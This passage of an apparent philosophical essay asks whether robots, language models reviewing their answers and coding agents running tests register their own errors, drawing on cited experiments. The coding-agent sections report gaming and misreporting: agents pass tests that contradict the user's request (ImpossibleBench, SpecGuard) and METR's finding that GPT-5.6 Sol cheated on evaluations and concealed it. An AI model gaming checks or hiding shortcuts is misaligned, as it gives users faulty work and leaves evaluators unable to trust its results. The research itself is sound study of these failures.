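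This program reacts to bad results without predicting anything, whereas Tam-Tam predicts without preferring one rhythm to another. *An Enactive Approach to Autonomous Agent and Robot Learning*, by Olivier Georgeon, Christian Wolf and Simon Gay, combines interactional motivation with attempts that can fail. In each cycle, the agent tries a *sensorimotor scheme*, which joins an action with a sensation, and then receives feedback from the environment on whether that scheme or a different one occurred. For example, an agent that tries to "step forward and feel nothing" may instead step forward and bump into something. According to *Enactive Robot Learning* (2013), on Georgeon's research blog, the paper also tests the approach on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot.

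*Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2018) compares an enactive agent with a conventional reinforcement learner. The conventional learner typically works with a description of its surroundings, such as its position as an outside observer would see it. The enactive agent starts with the interaction it intends and has to discover regularities in how its attempts turn out. Its errors are therefore easier to describe from its own point of view, because it can register both the interaction it intended and the one that occurred, and a failed attempt is a difference between them.

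### A robot that plays to correct its predictions

Physical robots have long predicted what they will sense. Maja Mataric's robot Toto, which Stojanov and colleagues also discuss, had twelve sonars and a compass. It divided a building floor into stretches where its readings stayed the same while it kept doing the same action. It then used the links between these stretches to predict its readings on the way to a goal.

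*Reducing Intuitive-Physics Prediction Error through Playing* describes a mobile robot with a built-in model of how things move, much like the physics engine in a video game. To calibrate the model, the robot generates its own behaviour to find out where its predictions are inaccurate. Its prediction errors fell over a few tens of interaction cycles. Observers described its behaviour as playful.

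A model's prediction errors can fall without the model improving. The blog post on Shea's paper mentions the *dark room problem*, which asks why a creature that aimed only to avoid surprises wouldn't stay in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. A robot could likewise reduce its errors by parking in front of a blank wall. This robot's playful behaviour counts against that explanation, because a parked robot wouldn't look as if it were playing. But the problem shows that accurate prediction can't be the only standard for a robot that is supposed to do anything. An animal has another reason to leave the dark room, since it will starve if it stays.

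The four questions separate these systems as follows:

| System | Anticipates | Registers a mismatch | Is guided by it | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry program | How much reward will follow | Yes, as a temporal-difference error | Yes, through its estimates | Designer sets the rewards |
| Tam-Tam | When the next tap will come | Yes, as an early or late tap | Yes, it changes its candidate rhythms | Designer selects for accurate timing |
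| "Pained" and "pleased" program | Nothing | No, only a bad result | It switches after a bad result | Designer sets the values |
| Playing robot | How its interactions will turn out | Yes, as a prediction error | Yes, it recalibrates its model | Designer builds in the aim of calibrating |

### Does a physical outcome make the error the robot's own?

*Robot car remote controlled by brain-inspired cognitive architecture* (Georgeon, 2024) lists the parts of a cheap robot, including an ultrasonic distance sensor and a motion sensor. Suppose such a robot measures 50 centimetres to an object ahead, tries to drive forward 10 centimetres, and predicts a new reading of 40, but the reading is 46. If the motion sensor shows that the robot hardly moved, its wheels probably slipped. If it shows that the robot moved normally, the object may have rolled away.

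The berry game's designer could change a reward of 1 to 3 by editing a line, but nobody can change the 46 to a 40 just by deciding to. The IDEAL Course's *Radical interactionist robot* makes a related distinction by describing the links between a robot's program and the world as physical effects, not transfers of data. The robot's prediction depends on an object that neither its program nor its designer fully controls, so it is harder to say that the error exists only because of the designer's choice.

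But the same is true, to a lesser extent, of the berry program. Its designer chose what a berry is worth, but not whether the program's estimate for the stream would be accurate. The robot's designer has more influence than the example suggests. The program receives the distance reading as a number, and she decides how far that number may differ from the prediction before the program responds. If she allows 10 centimetres, a reading of 46 counts as a success.

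A reward can also be physical. The IDEAL Course describes experimenters who train a robot by pressing a "reward button" when it does what they want. The button is a physical object, like the one in front of the robot's sensor, but pressing it expresses the experimenter's approval. If the robot predicts a press that doesn't come, it has made a real error about the button, but it may not have failed at anything that matters to it. A heavier button or a more elaborate body wouldn't settle that question, and Bishop and Nasuto would still consider the machine a tin-can robot.

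A physical outcome therefore makes the error depend less on the designer's decisions, but it does not make the standard the robot's own. The lack of its own standard is an obstacle only on the self-maintenance reading, since both the berry program and the robot pass on the functional reading.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but suggest battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. Learned competence is a more interesting candidate than battery state, because a robot's body survives a flat battery. As a robot's wheels wear down, its old calibration becomes inaccurate, so it has to keep interacting with things to keep predicting them accurately. If its predictions got bad enough, it might get trapped in a corner and lose the chance to improve them. Its errors would then threaten the interaction it needs to correct them, much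 as neglect threatens the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and Almendros describe. The same could happen to a simulated robot, which can get trapped in a virtual corner.

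## A language model that reviews its own answer

When a language model reviews its own answer, a person or program sends the answer back with an instruction to check it, and the model either keeps the answer or writes another. AI researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when no search engine, test or person tells the model whether it was right. The model gets no new information from the world, whereas a robot that drives towards a wall gets a new distance reading, which may contradict its prediction.

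Such a review can help even if everything the model had learned about the question was already in its weights when it first answered, because a model doesn't use everything it has learned in every answer. Suppose it answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. During the review it may write that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra, which fits badly with its answer, and then change "Sydney" to "Canberra".

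### When a review raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then checks its answers and flags 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60 per cent) and 8 of the 80 right ones (10 per cent). It tries the 20 flagged questions again and gets half of them right. With the 72 right answers it left alone, it now has 82 right answers.

If the check flags 16 of the right answers (20 per cent) instead of 8, only 64 right answers are left unflagged. Half of the 28 flagged questions come out right, which adds 14, so accuracy falls to 78 per cent. If the check flagged 12 right answers, the gains and losses would cancel out.

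The result also depends on how good the model was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that the review makes right, and the *harm rate* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong:

change in accuracy = share wrong at first × recovery rate − share right at first × harm rate

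In the example that ended at 82 per cent, the recovery rate is 30 per cent and the harm rate is 5 per cent, so accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. With the same rates, a model that started at 95 per cent would fall to about 92 per cent, because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

Accuracy after a review is therefore a poor measure of error detection. The check that lowered accuracy to 78 per cent still flagged wrong answers three times as often as right ones, so it was responding to errors. Accuracy can also rise without any detection. A model that gets 20 per cent right at first and 40 per cent on a second attempt with clearer instructions will improve if it replaces every answer without checking any. A better measure is how much more often the model flags wrong answers than right ones.

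### What happened when researchers tried it

Early results were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which several models answered questions, wrote feedback on their answers, and answered again. On a sample of school maths problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 per cent to 38.1 after one review.

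Other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that those experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Revising could not lower the score, because the process stopped once an answer was right. Without the correct answers, the model had to decide which of its answers to keep, and it did this badly.

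Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers had worked on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for the purpose, or on a few tasks that suited it.

More recent results are mixed. Zhang tested 29 models whose weights are public on school maths, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and problems about cause and effect. This gave 82 combinations of model and task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of them, including 20 of the 28 with yes-or-no questions. Two of Meta's Llama models show how differently the same recovery rate can turn out:

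| | Right at first | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on 1,319 maths problems | 230 | 381 | 44 | 567 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on 3,270 yes-or-no questions | 2,921 | 122 | 159 | 2,884 |

Both models corrected 35 per cent of their wrong answers. The larger one changed only 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 19.1 per cent for the smaller one, but its overall accuracy still fell because it had few wrong answers to correct. The smaller model's large gain isn't strong evidence that it detected errors, since almost any second attempt might improve on a poor first one.

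Zhang also compared five wordings of the request for a review, using 11 models and the yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy fell with all five, and wordings that pushed harder for a change introduced more errors than they corrected. So a model that changes its answer may be responding to the instruction rather than to a mistake.

The clearest case of error detection comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They showed the model each of its answers, asked whether it was correct, yes or no, and then asked for a final answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. The model always produced the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the gain.

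Gemma rejected 32 per cent of its wrong answers but only 2 per cent of its right ones. It then replaced 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27 per cent of the wrong answers it had approved. About a third of the replacements were right. The model missed most of its errors, which is compatible with Bickhard's condition.

### Reasoning models that change course

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further to write out long working before it gives a final answer. The working often contains the word "wait", followed by what looks like a second thought, even when nobody has asked the model to review its answer.

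*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, and tracked what happened to the first answer in each solution. More than 90 per cent of the later passages of reflection left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. Together, these passages raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

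The models may detect errors more often than these figures suggest. Many of the first answers were already right, and a good check should confirm a right answer. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after the first stated answer, so their figures would leave out any slip that a model noticed and fixed before then.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the working. They gave small models extra training in reasoning and used another model to find places where the working abandoned one approach for another. In 320,000 maths solutions from the smallest model, only 2.6 per cent contained such a change. Those solutions were right 14 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rest.

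A model might change course mainly when a solution is already going badly. Adjusting for which problem the model was solving reduced the gap to about 8 points. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the remaining gap, but one attempt at a problem can still go worse than another.

When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added a prompt to reconsider, accuracy in maths rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, so part of the gain may have come from more careful work rather than from finding a mistake.

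*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to take "wait" at face value. The researchers made a reasoning model change course more often by adding a particular pattern to its internal activity, without introducing a mistake into its working. The pattern also appeared in many places where the model carried on as before, so it isn't simply an error signal. The model may sometimes write "wait" because it has registered an error, but the word alone doesn't establish that.

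### The same mistake in someone else's message

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. The false claim that 1 + 1 is 3 appeared either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own answer, which the model then had to continue.

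Models often corrected an error in the user's text but not the same error in their own. Tsui calls this difference a *self-correction blind spot*. If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in only 28 when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

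These figures don't show how often models miss their own mistakes in everyday use, because Tsui inserted the errors into the models' answers. He also took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of these, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the others.

The blind spot seems to come largely from training. Ordinary training examples contain polished answers and almost no corrections. Reasoning models, whose training examples contain many corrections, had a small blind spot or none. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the other models' blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, without changing any weights. So "Wait" can lead a model to correct an error when researchers add it, even though a model writing the word itself is only weak evidence that it has detected an error.

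To meet Bickhard's condition, a model must be able to recognise an error and use the mismatch to guide what it does next. Without the added "Wait", many of these models continued as if their answer were correct. Tsui increased corrections in two small models by shifting their internal activity towards the pattern it had when the text came from a user. It is unclear whether the unaided models detected the error but did not act on it, or never detected it.

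### Does the model use the signal?

Researchers can look for an error signal inside a model by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether its answer is wrong. They often score a probe by how reliably it assigns wrong answers a higher chance of error than right ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used probes to detect errors in nine models' solutions to maths problems. For one small model, the probe scored 0.95 on one set of solutions and 0.80 on another. After only the first step of the working, it scored 0.79, while a classifier given only the text of that step scored 0.59. Yet when the model rated its confidence out of 5, it averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

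The probe results alone don't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models detect their own errors internally but express confidence in the wrong answers. Activity that varies with whether an answer is wrong may be informative only to the people who read it, like the rings in a tree trunk. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from its own probe results, saying they don't establish that the model uses the signal when it writes.

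To test whether the signal could improve answers, Yuan and colleagues tried changing it, using it to choose among solutions, and using it to trigger new attempts. None of this helped much. Even when they asked for retries only on solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but the retry result suggests that a model might instead register an error and lack the ability to fix it.

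*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fail to use such signals, since they keep working after they reach a right answer. A probe could detect when a reasoning model had reached a right answer partway through its working. Stopping the model at that point shortened its output by up to 24 per cent without reducing accuracy. This shows that the model didn't use the information efficiently, but it may still have used it to some extent.

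The better test is to interfere with the signal and see whether the model's verdict changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma. When they scrambled the answer the model was supposed to check, it could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They then restored the normal activity at the line break straight after the answer, which recovered about 74 per cent of the lost ability. Restoring the activity at two later places had no effect, even though a probe could read information about the verdict there too.

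So some of the information that researchers can read inside a single model affects its verdict, and some apparently doesn't. But removing only the activity at the line break changed nothing, apparently because the last fragment of the answer carried the same information. The restored activity may also have carried information about what the answer was, not just whether it was correct. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a model uses an internal signal to detect its errors.

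Some signals that seem hidden may already affect the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the apparent hidden knowledge to badly calibrated outputs. Gemma's verdicts show how this can happen. The model approved 68 per cent of its wrong answers because it was strongly biased towards "yes", but the probe's score closely followed how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". A program that treated a weak "yes" as a warning could catch more errors without looking inside the model.

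Engineers can also build a system that uses a signal the model itself does not use. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes that predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy whether a model had added correctly. When a probe flagged a step in a longer calculation, a program prompted the model to redo that step, and accuracy improved. Detecting the error does affect what happens next here, but the system that detects it consists of the model, the probe and the program.

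### A contradiction about Canberra

If a model answers that Sydney is Australia's capital and its review then turns up the fact that parliament meets in Canberra, the model may have detected an error about Australia, according to the coherence-checking account. The two claims conflict because both are about the same country, and the conflict leads the model to change its answer. The check is useful because the claims can come from different sources. The model may have learned where parliament meets from news reports, and "Sydney" from writers who assumed that the biggest city was the capital.

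Comparing several answers to the same question works in a similar way. Huang and colleagues found that taking the most common of nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in school maths from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, agreement among five answers scored 0.82 as a predictor of which answers were wrong. Disagreement among a model's own outputs is therefore evidence of error. But in both cases a separate program compared the answers, so these results don't show that the model itself detected the disagreement.

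Bickhard could accept all these figures for accuracy gains, blind spot size and probe scores, and still object that the review only compares codes with codes, as in the sceptics' circle. If "Sydney" represents nothing for the model, neither does "parliament", and comparing the two doesn't change that. The same objection would apply to a review that caught every mistake.

If researchers could read an error signal that never affected the model, the error would exist only for the researchers, as Bickhard says. In the experiment that restored Gemma's activity, the signal seems to affect the model's verdict, which counts against describing every model this way. The experiment also supports the coherence account's assumption that a system can have a second, partly independent way of evaluating what it has produced.

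Even on the functional reading, the model has to anticipate something. The post robot was set to reach forty strides and didn't, but a model that answers "Sydney" isn't obviously set to enter any particular state. One candidate for an anticipation is the activity after Gemma's answer, which predicted the verdict before anyone had asked for one. If the model were in some sense prepared to approve its answer, a "no" could count as a failed anticipation. But a probe that can predict the verdict from this activity doesn't show that the model was anticipating it.

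That anticipation would also be about the model's own verdict, not a city. Bickhard could say that a review represents, at most, a poor fit between an answer and the model's other outputs. A defender of the coherence account would reply that the fit is poor only because of the outputs' content about Australia. The experiments can't settle this, because both sides would expect the same results.

The standard is the model's own only on the functional reading, as with the berry program, because the requirement that the answer be correct comes from the model's training and from whoever asked for the review.

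This kind of review can't catch a mistake that all the model's training texts share. If those texts had put the parliament in Sydney too, the model would find no contradiction and would probably give the same wrong answer if asked nine times. A person who had read only those texts would be just as confident, but she could discover the mistake by going to Sydney and looking for the parliament.

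## A coding agent that runs tests

A language model reviewing its own answer can compare it only with more of its own output, but a coding agent can run its code and may get a result that differs from the one it predicted.

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value when the numbers are in order, or the number halfway between the two middle values if there are two. The user also supplies a test that runs the function on [1, 2, 3, 4] and expects 2.5.

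### One failed test, step by step

1. The model writes a function that sorts the list, divides its length by two, rounds down, and returns the number at that position. Programmers count positions from zero, so for a list of three this gives position 1, the true middle. For a list of four it gives position 2, which holds the 3.
2. The model writes a command to run the test, and the surrounding program carries it out.
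3. The test runs the function, gets 3, compares it with 2.5, and produces a message that it expected 2.5 but got 3.
4. The surrounding program adds this message to the model's input.
5. The model rewrites the function so that it averages the two middle numbers when the list has an even length.
6. The agent runs the test again. The function returns 2.5, the test passes, and the agent reports that it has finished.

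The mismatch shows up in step 3, when a line of code compares two numbers, and it changes what the model writes in step 5. If the user had tested only [1, 2, 3], the agent would have given the user the faulty function. The model may make the same mistake in a new conversation, but the test will still be in the user's files and would catch it again.

The 2.5 is the user's anticipation, and the test would check for it even if a person had written the function. The agent's own anticipation, if it has one, is that the test will pass. The agent stops when the test passes and keeps working when it fails. By offering this function as finished, the agent in effect treats it as one that will pass, which resembles the implicit predication in Bickhard's A/B machine. By contrast, the model that answered "Sydney" wasn't clearly prepared for any particular result.

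However, a failed test isn't always a mismatch. An agent may run a test before repairing a fault, to confirm that the fault is there. It is then prepared for the test to fail, so a pass would be the mismatch.

Running the function also partly answers the objection that a review compares codes only with codes. The 3 depended on what the function did when the computer ran it. The model received it as text, but didn't write that text itself. If a program's environment can include the files on a computer, the agent acted on its environment and got back a result it wasn't prepared for.

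### Tests the agent writes for itself

Users often supply no test, so the agent writes one. If the model puts 2.5 into a test file before it runs the function, nobody else chose that number, so the agent produced the anticipation itself. This brings the agent closer to the woman on the stairs, who formed her own expectation about the next step.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied how often coding agents write their own tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.2 for only 2.4 per cent, but the two solved similar shares, 74.4 and 71.8 per cent.

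The test files contained more statements that displayed values than statements that predicted them. An *assertion* is a line that states what must be true, such as that the result equals 2.5, and raises an error otherwise. A print statement just displays the result. On the problems that it solved and wrote test files for, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that displayed values and 5 assertions per problem. For each of the five models whose files Chen and colleagues analysed, more than half of the assertions required an exact value.

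A model whose code prints 3 may still have expected 2.5. But the file doesn't contain the expected value, so the model has to register any mismatch when it processes the output.

Chen and colleagues also ran four models with changed instructions. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write new test files, it began doing so on 93.2 per cent of the problems but still solved 359 of the 500, with 27 newly solved problems offsetting 27 newly failed ones. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that usually wrote tests, solved 13 fewer problems when told not to. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the results don't rule out a real loss. The agents could still run a project's existing tests, so these results aren't evidence that running code is useless.

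A test the agent writes may be of little help because it can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. If the model takes "median" to mean the higher of the two middle values, it will write a function that returns the higher value and a test that expects it, so the test will pass. Asking a friend which of the Müller-Lyer lines looks longer is similarly unhelpful, because he sees the same illusion.

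Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found this weakness in longer projects. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests, taken from the histories of 140 real projects. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never received the results. On average, the final code passed every hidden test in 51 per cent of the chains. The agents tended to submit work once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

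An unnoticed mistake can cause errors in later work. If the agent is next asked for a program that flags unusual house prices, and that program uses the faulty median function, it may flag the wrong houses even if every new line is correct. In the experiment, requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. This was partly because the requests that followed a mistake were harder, but a substantial gap remained when the agents attempted the same requests on the developers' own code.

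### What one word from outside adds

In another version of the experiment, the agent received a message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent, and individual models gained between 1 and 22 percentage points. The repairs also did some damage, since the share of chains in which a working test later broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

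When Cuadron and Gupta restarted agents on the same code without the message, it didn't help, so the gain came from the verdict and not merely from a second attempt. This is good evidence that a registered failure guides the agent's work, although the agent could not have reliably produced the verdict by itself. When the models judged finished code without running hidden tests, they were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

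The message about the median function reports the failure and also gives the input, the expected result and the actual one. When Cuadron and Gupta tested two models, a single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of rejection with no details. After eight rounds of such rejection, more than 40 per cent of the mistakes remained. An agent can therefore detect that something is wrong and be unable to find out what, like the robot whose counter stopped at eleven.

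### When the test is wrong

Now suppose the user writes 3 in her test by mistake. The agent writes a correct function, which returns 2.5, and the test fails. The message has the same form as before, with the two numbers swapped. It shows that the function's result differs from the value in the test, but not which one is wrong.

The agent also has evidence besides the test. The user asked for a median, and the model has probably processed many correct explanations of medians. The agent could conclude that the test is wrong and tell her. It could also change the function to return 3, which would pass the test but give her something she didn't ask for.

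Faulty tests are common enough to have undermined SWE-bench Verified, even though engineers had already screened its problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent:

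| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would fail the tests. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three faults. Its description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

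OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, so 59.4 per cent isn't an estimate for all 500. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least about 16 per cent of the whole set is faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

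People grade the agent's work afterwards using the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which the agent doesn't see. When one of these tests rejects correct code, the observers record an error that the agent never registers, but in this case they are mistaken. An outsider's standard can therefore be clear and easy to apply and still misdescribe what the outsider wanted.

Agents make similar mistakes when they write checks for other people's code. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents each wrote checks that matched the description for at most 63 per cent of 291 tasks. Their false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the description.

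A false verdict may do little harm if it is vague. Cuadron and Gupta sometimes told agents that correct work had failed, and about 98 per cent of the needless repairs left the code working. A test that wrongly expects 3 is more dangerous because it gives the agent a specific wrong result to produce.

### Which standard agents follow

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such conflicts on purpose by changing tests in existing benchmarks so that no solution could both satisfy the description and pass. One change replaced a correct expected answer of 2 with 3. They told the agents to put the description first and to stop if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had followed the test instead of the description.

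GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered SWE-bench problems when the researchers changed one expected value, and 54 per cent when they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. On self-contained programming puzzles with one changed value, it passed only 2.9 per cent. So GPT-5 departed from the description much more often in realistic tasks than in simple ones.

Letting the models resubmit after a failure message raised their average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench problems from 80 to 83 per cent. It also raised the rate of improper passes on problems with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 per cent. The failure message guides the agent towards passing the test, whether or not the test is right.

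The agents may have failed to notice the conflict, or they may have noticed it and followed the test anyway. Zhong and colleagues gave them the option of ending the task by flagging it for a person. With this option, GPT-5's rate of improper passes fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's fell from 49 to 12, while performance on sound problems dropped only a little. This suggests that both models could often detect the conflict, even in tasks where they would otherwise have satisfied the faulty tests. Claude Opus 4.1's behaviour changed much less.

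Newer models still sometimes follow a test that contradicts the task. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives a headline rate of 81 per cent for OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives 37.5 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, or 20 per cent with an instruction against such behaviour. The same instruction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 45 to 37.5 per cent. The test sets may differ too much to rank the companies' models.

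Detecting a conflict in advance is also difficult. Biyani and Dvijotham asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether a task and its tests were compatible, and took the majority of five verdicts. This method wrongly classed 39.8 per cent of the conflicting tasks as compatible. They then had one agent state the intended behaviour formally without seeing the tests, had another state what the tests required, and compared the two statements. With this method, the figure was only 8.1 per cent. The second method reached no verdict on about a third of the tasks, so it didn't find more conflicts than the first. It made far fewer confident mistakes partly because it kept the two sources independent until the comparison, as the woman did when she used a ruler instead of looking at the lines again.

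On the functional reading, whether an agent makes an error by its own standard when it changes a correct median function to return 3 depends on what guides it. If only passing the test guides the agent, it has succeeded, just as the post robot succeeded when its bumper switch stuck. If the request also guides it, the agent has met one standard by breaking another. GPT-5's behaviour suggests that both the test and the request can guide it, and that the balance depends on small details of the instructions. On puzzles with contradictory tests, different wordings of the instructions moved its rate of improper passes between 92 per cent and 1 per cent.

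### One model, three scores

Researchers who measure AI systems' abilities have to decide whether such a pass counts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

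| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The estimates come from the same runs, so the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is due entirely to how those runs were scored. When METR rejected a result that a test had accepted, the observers registered an error that the test did not.

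The model may have been able to tell the difference too. From its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared, METR concluded that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat. If a model hides a shortcut, something in its processing probably distinguishes the shortcut from a permitted solution. But a burglar who wears gloves also distinguishes legal acts from illegal ones, whether or not he accepts the law. A model could likewise predict which results its evaluators would reject without those results being failures by any standard of its own.

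### Is the failed test the agent's own failure?

The case for passing Bickhard's test is stronger for this agent than for a model that reviews its answer. The user could start the agent and leave. While she is away, the function returns 3, the test fails, and the model rewrites the function. Any explanation of the rewrite would have to mention the failure, because the agent would have stopped if the test had passed. The failure therefore affects what the agent does, as well as informing people who read the report later.

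The first three of the four questions have clear answers here. The agent is prepared for a pass, its processing differs when the test doesn't pass, and that difference changes the next version of the code. When the agent writes the test itself, it also chooses the number it expects. On the functional reading, this is enough to make the standard the agent's own.

The opposing case starts with the value the user's test expects, 2.5. The user decided that the function should compute a median, and she could ask for the larger middle value tomorrow without affecting the agent's ability to meet any need of its own. This changes only slightly if the agent writes the test. The model then works out the 2.5 itself, but it is still computing a median because the user asked for one.

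Failed tests also do not harm the agent, since the computer runs just as well after a hundred of them as after one. A company might withdraw a model that failed too often, but then people would have decided that the failures mattered.

These arguments are compatible. The mismatch is more than an observer's description even though the user chose the standard, but registering it doesn't give the agent a stake in medians.

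### A worker's borrowed standards

Most people also work to standards that somebody else chose. A bookkeeper's employer may want dates written with the month first. If the bookkeeper enters 7 October as 7/10 and then notices, the mistake is her own, even though she didn't choose the rule and may think it silly. If a borrowed standard couldn't also be one's own, most of what people do at work would be right or wrong only for their employers.

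One possible difference is that she could lose her job for making mistakes. But a chess club's volunteer bookkeeper, who could quit tomorrow without regret, can still get a date wrong, just as the woman with the crossword could get a word wrong.

A worker's ability to question the standard may be what matters. If the employer's instructions give the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, the bookkeeper can object, or enter 3 because he pays her while still believing it is wrong. The radio-controlled clock can only follow its signal. Her difference from a coding agent is less clear, because GPT-5 often flagged a faulty task when it had the option. Its response depended heavily on how the researchers worded their instructions, but the bookkeeper would also be more likely to object if her employer had invited objections.

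Cheating on a test also doesn't show that an agent has no norms. A call-centre worker may hang up on difficult callers to meet the company's target for average call length. She meets the target without helping those callers, much as a coding agent can pass a test without doing what the user needs. But the shortcut also serves the worker's own interests, since she may need the bonus to pay her rent. The explanation for the agent's cheating goes no further than passing the test, or the training that made passing more likely.

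This difference doesn't matter on the functional reading, because the bookkeeper and the agent both correct their work by a borrowed standard, but it is decisive on the self-maintenance reading. The bookkeeper can adopt her employer's standards because she already has some of her own, such as the need to eat and the need to avoid injury. If her employer no longer needs a bookkeeper, she has to find another way to pay for food, whereas nothing goes wrong for the agent if the user cancels the request for a median function and it stops.

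## A theorem prover with a proof checker: where the system ends

A test can show that the median function works on [1, 2, 3, 4], but showing that it works on every list takes a proof. Proofs can contain mistakes too, so some mathematicians and programmers write theirs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A small program called the *kernel* accepts or rejects the finished proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013.

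### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose a user wants to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. She writes this statement in Lean and proves it with *tactics*, which are commands that change what remains to prove:

1. One tactic assumes "P and Q", which leaves "Q and P" as the goal.
2. Another splits this goal into two goals, Q and P.
3. Two more take Q and then P from the assumption, and no goals remain.

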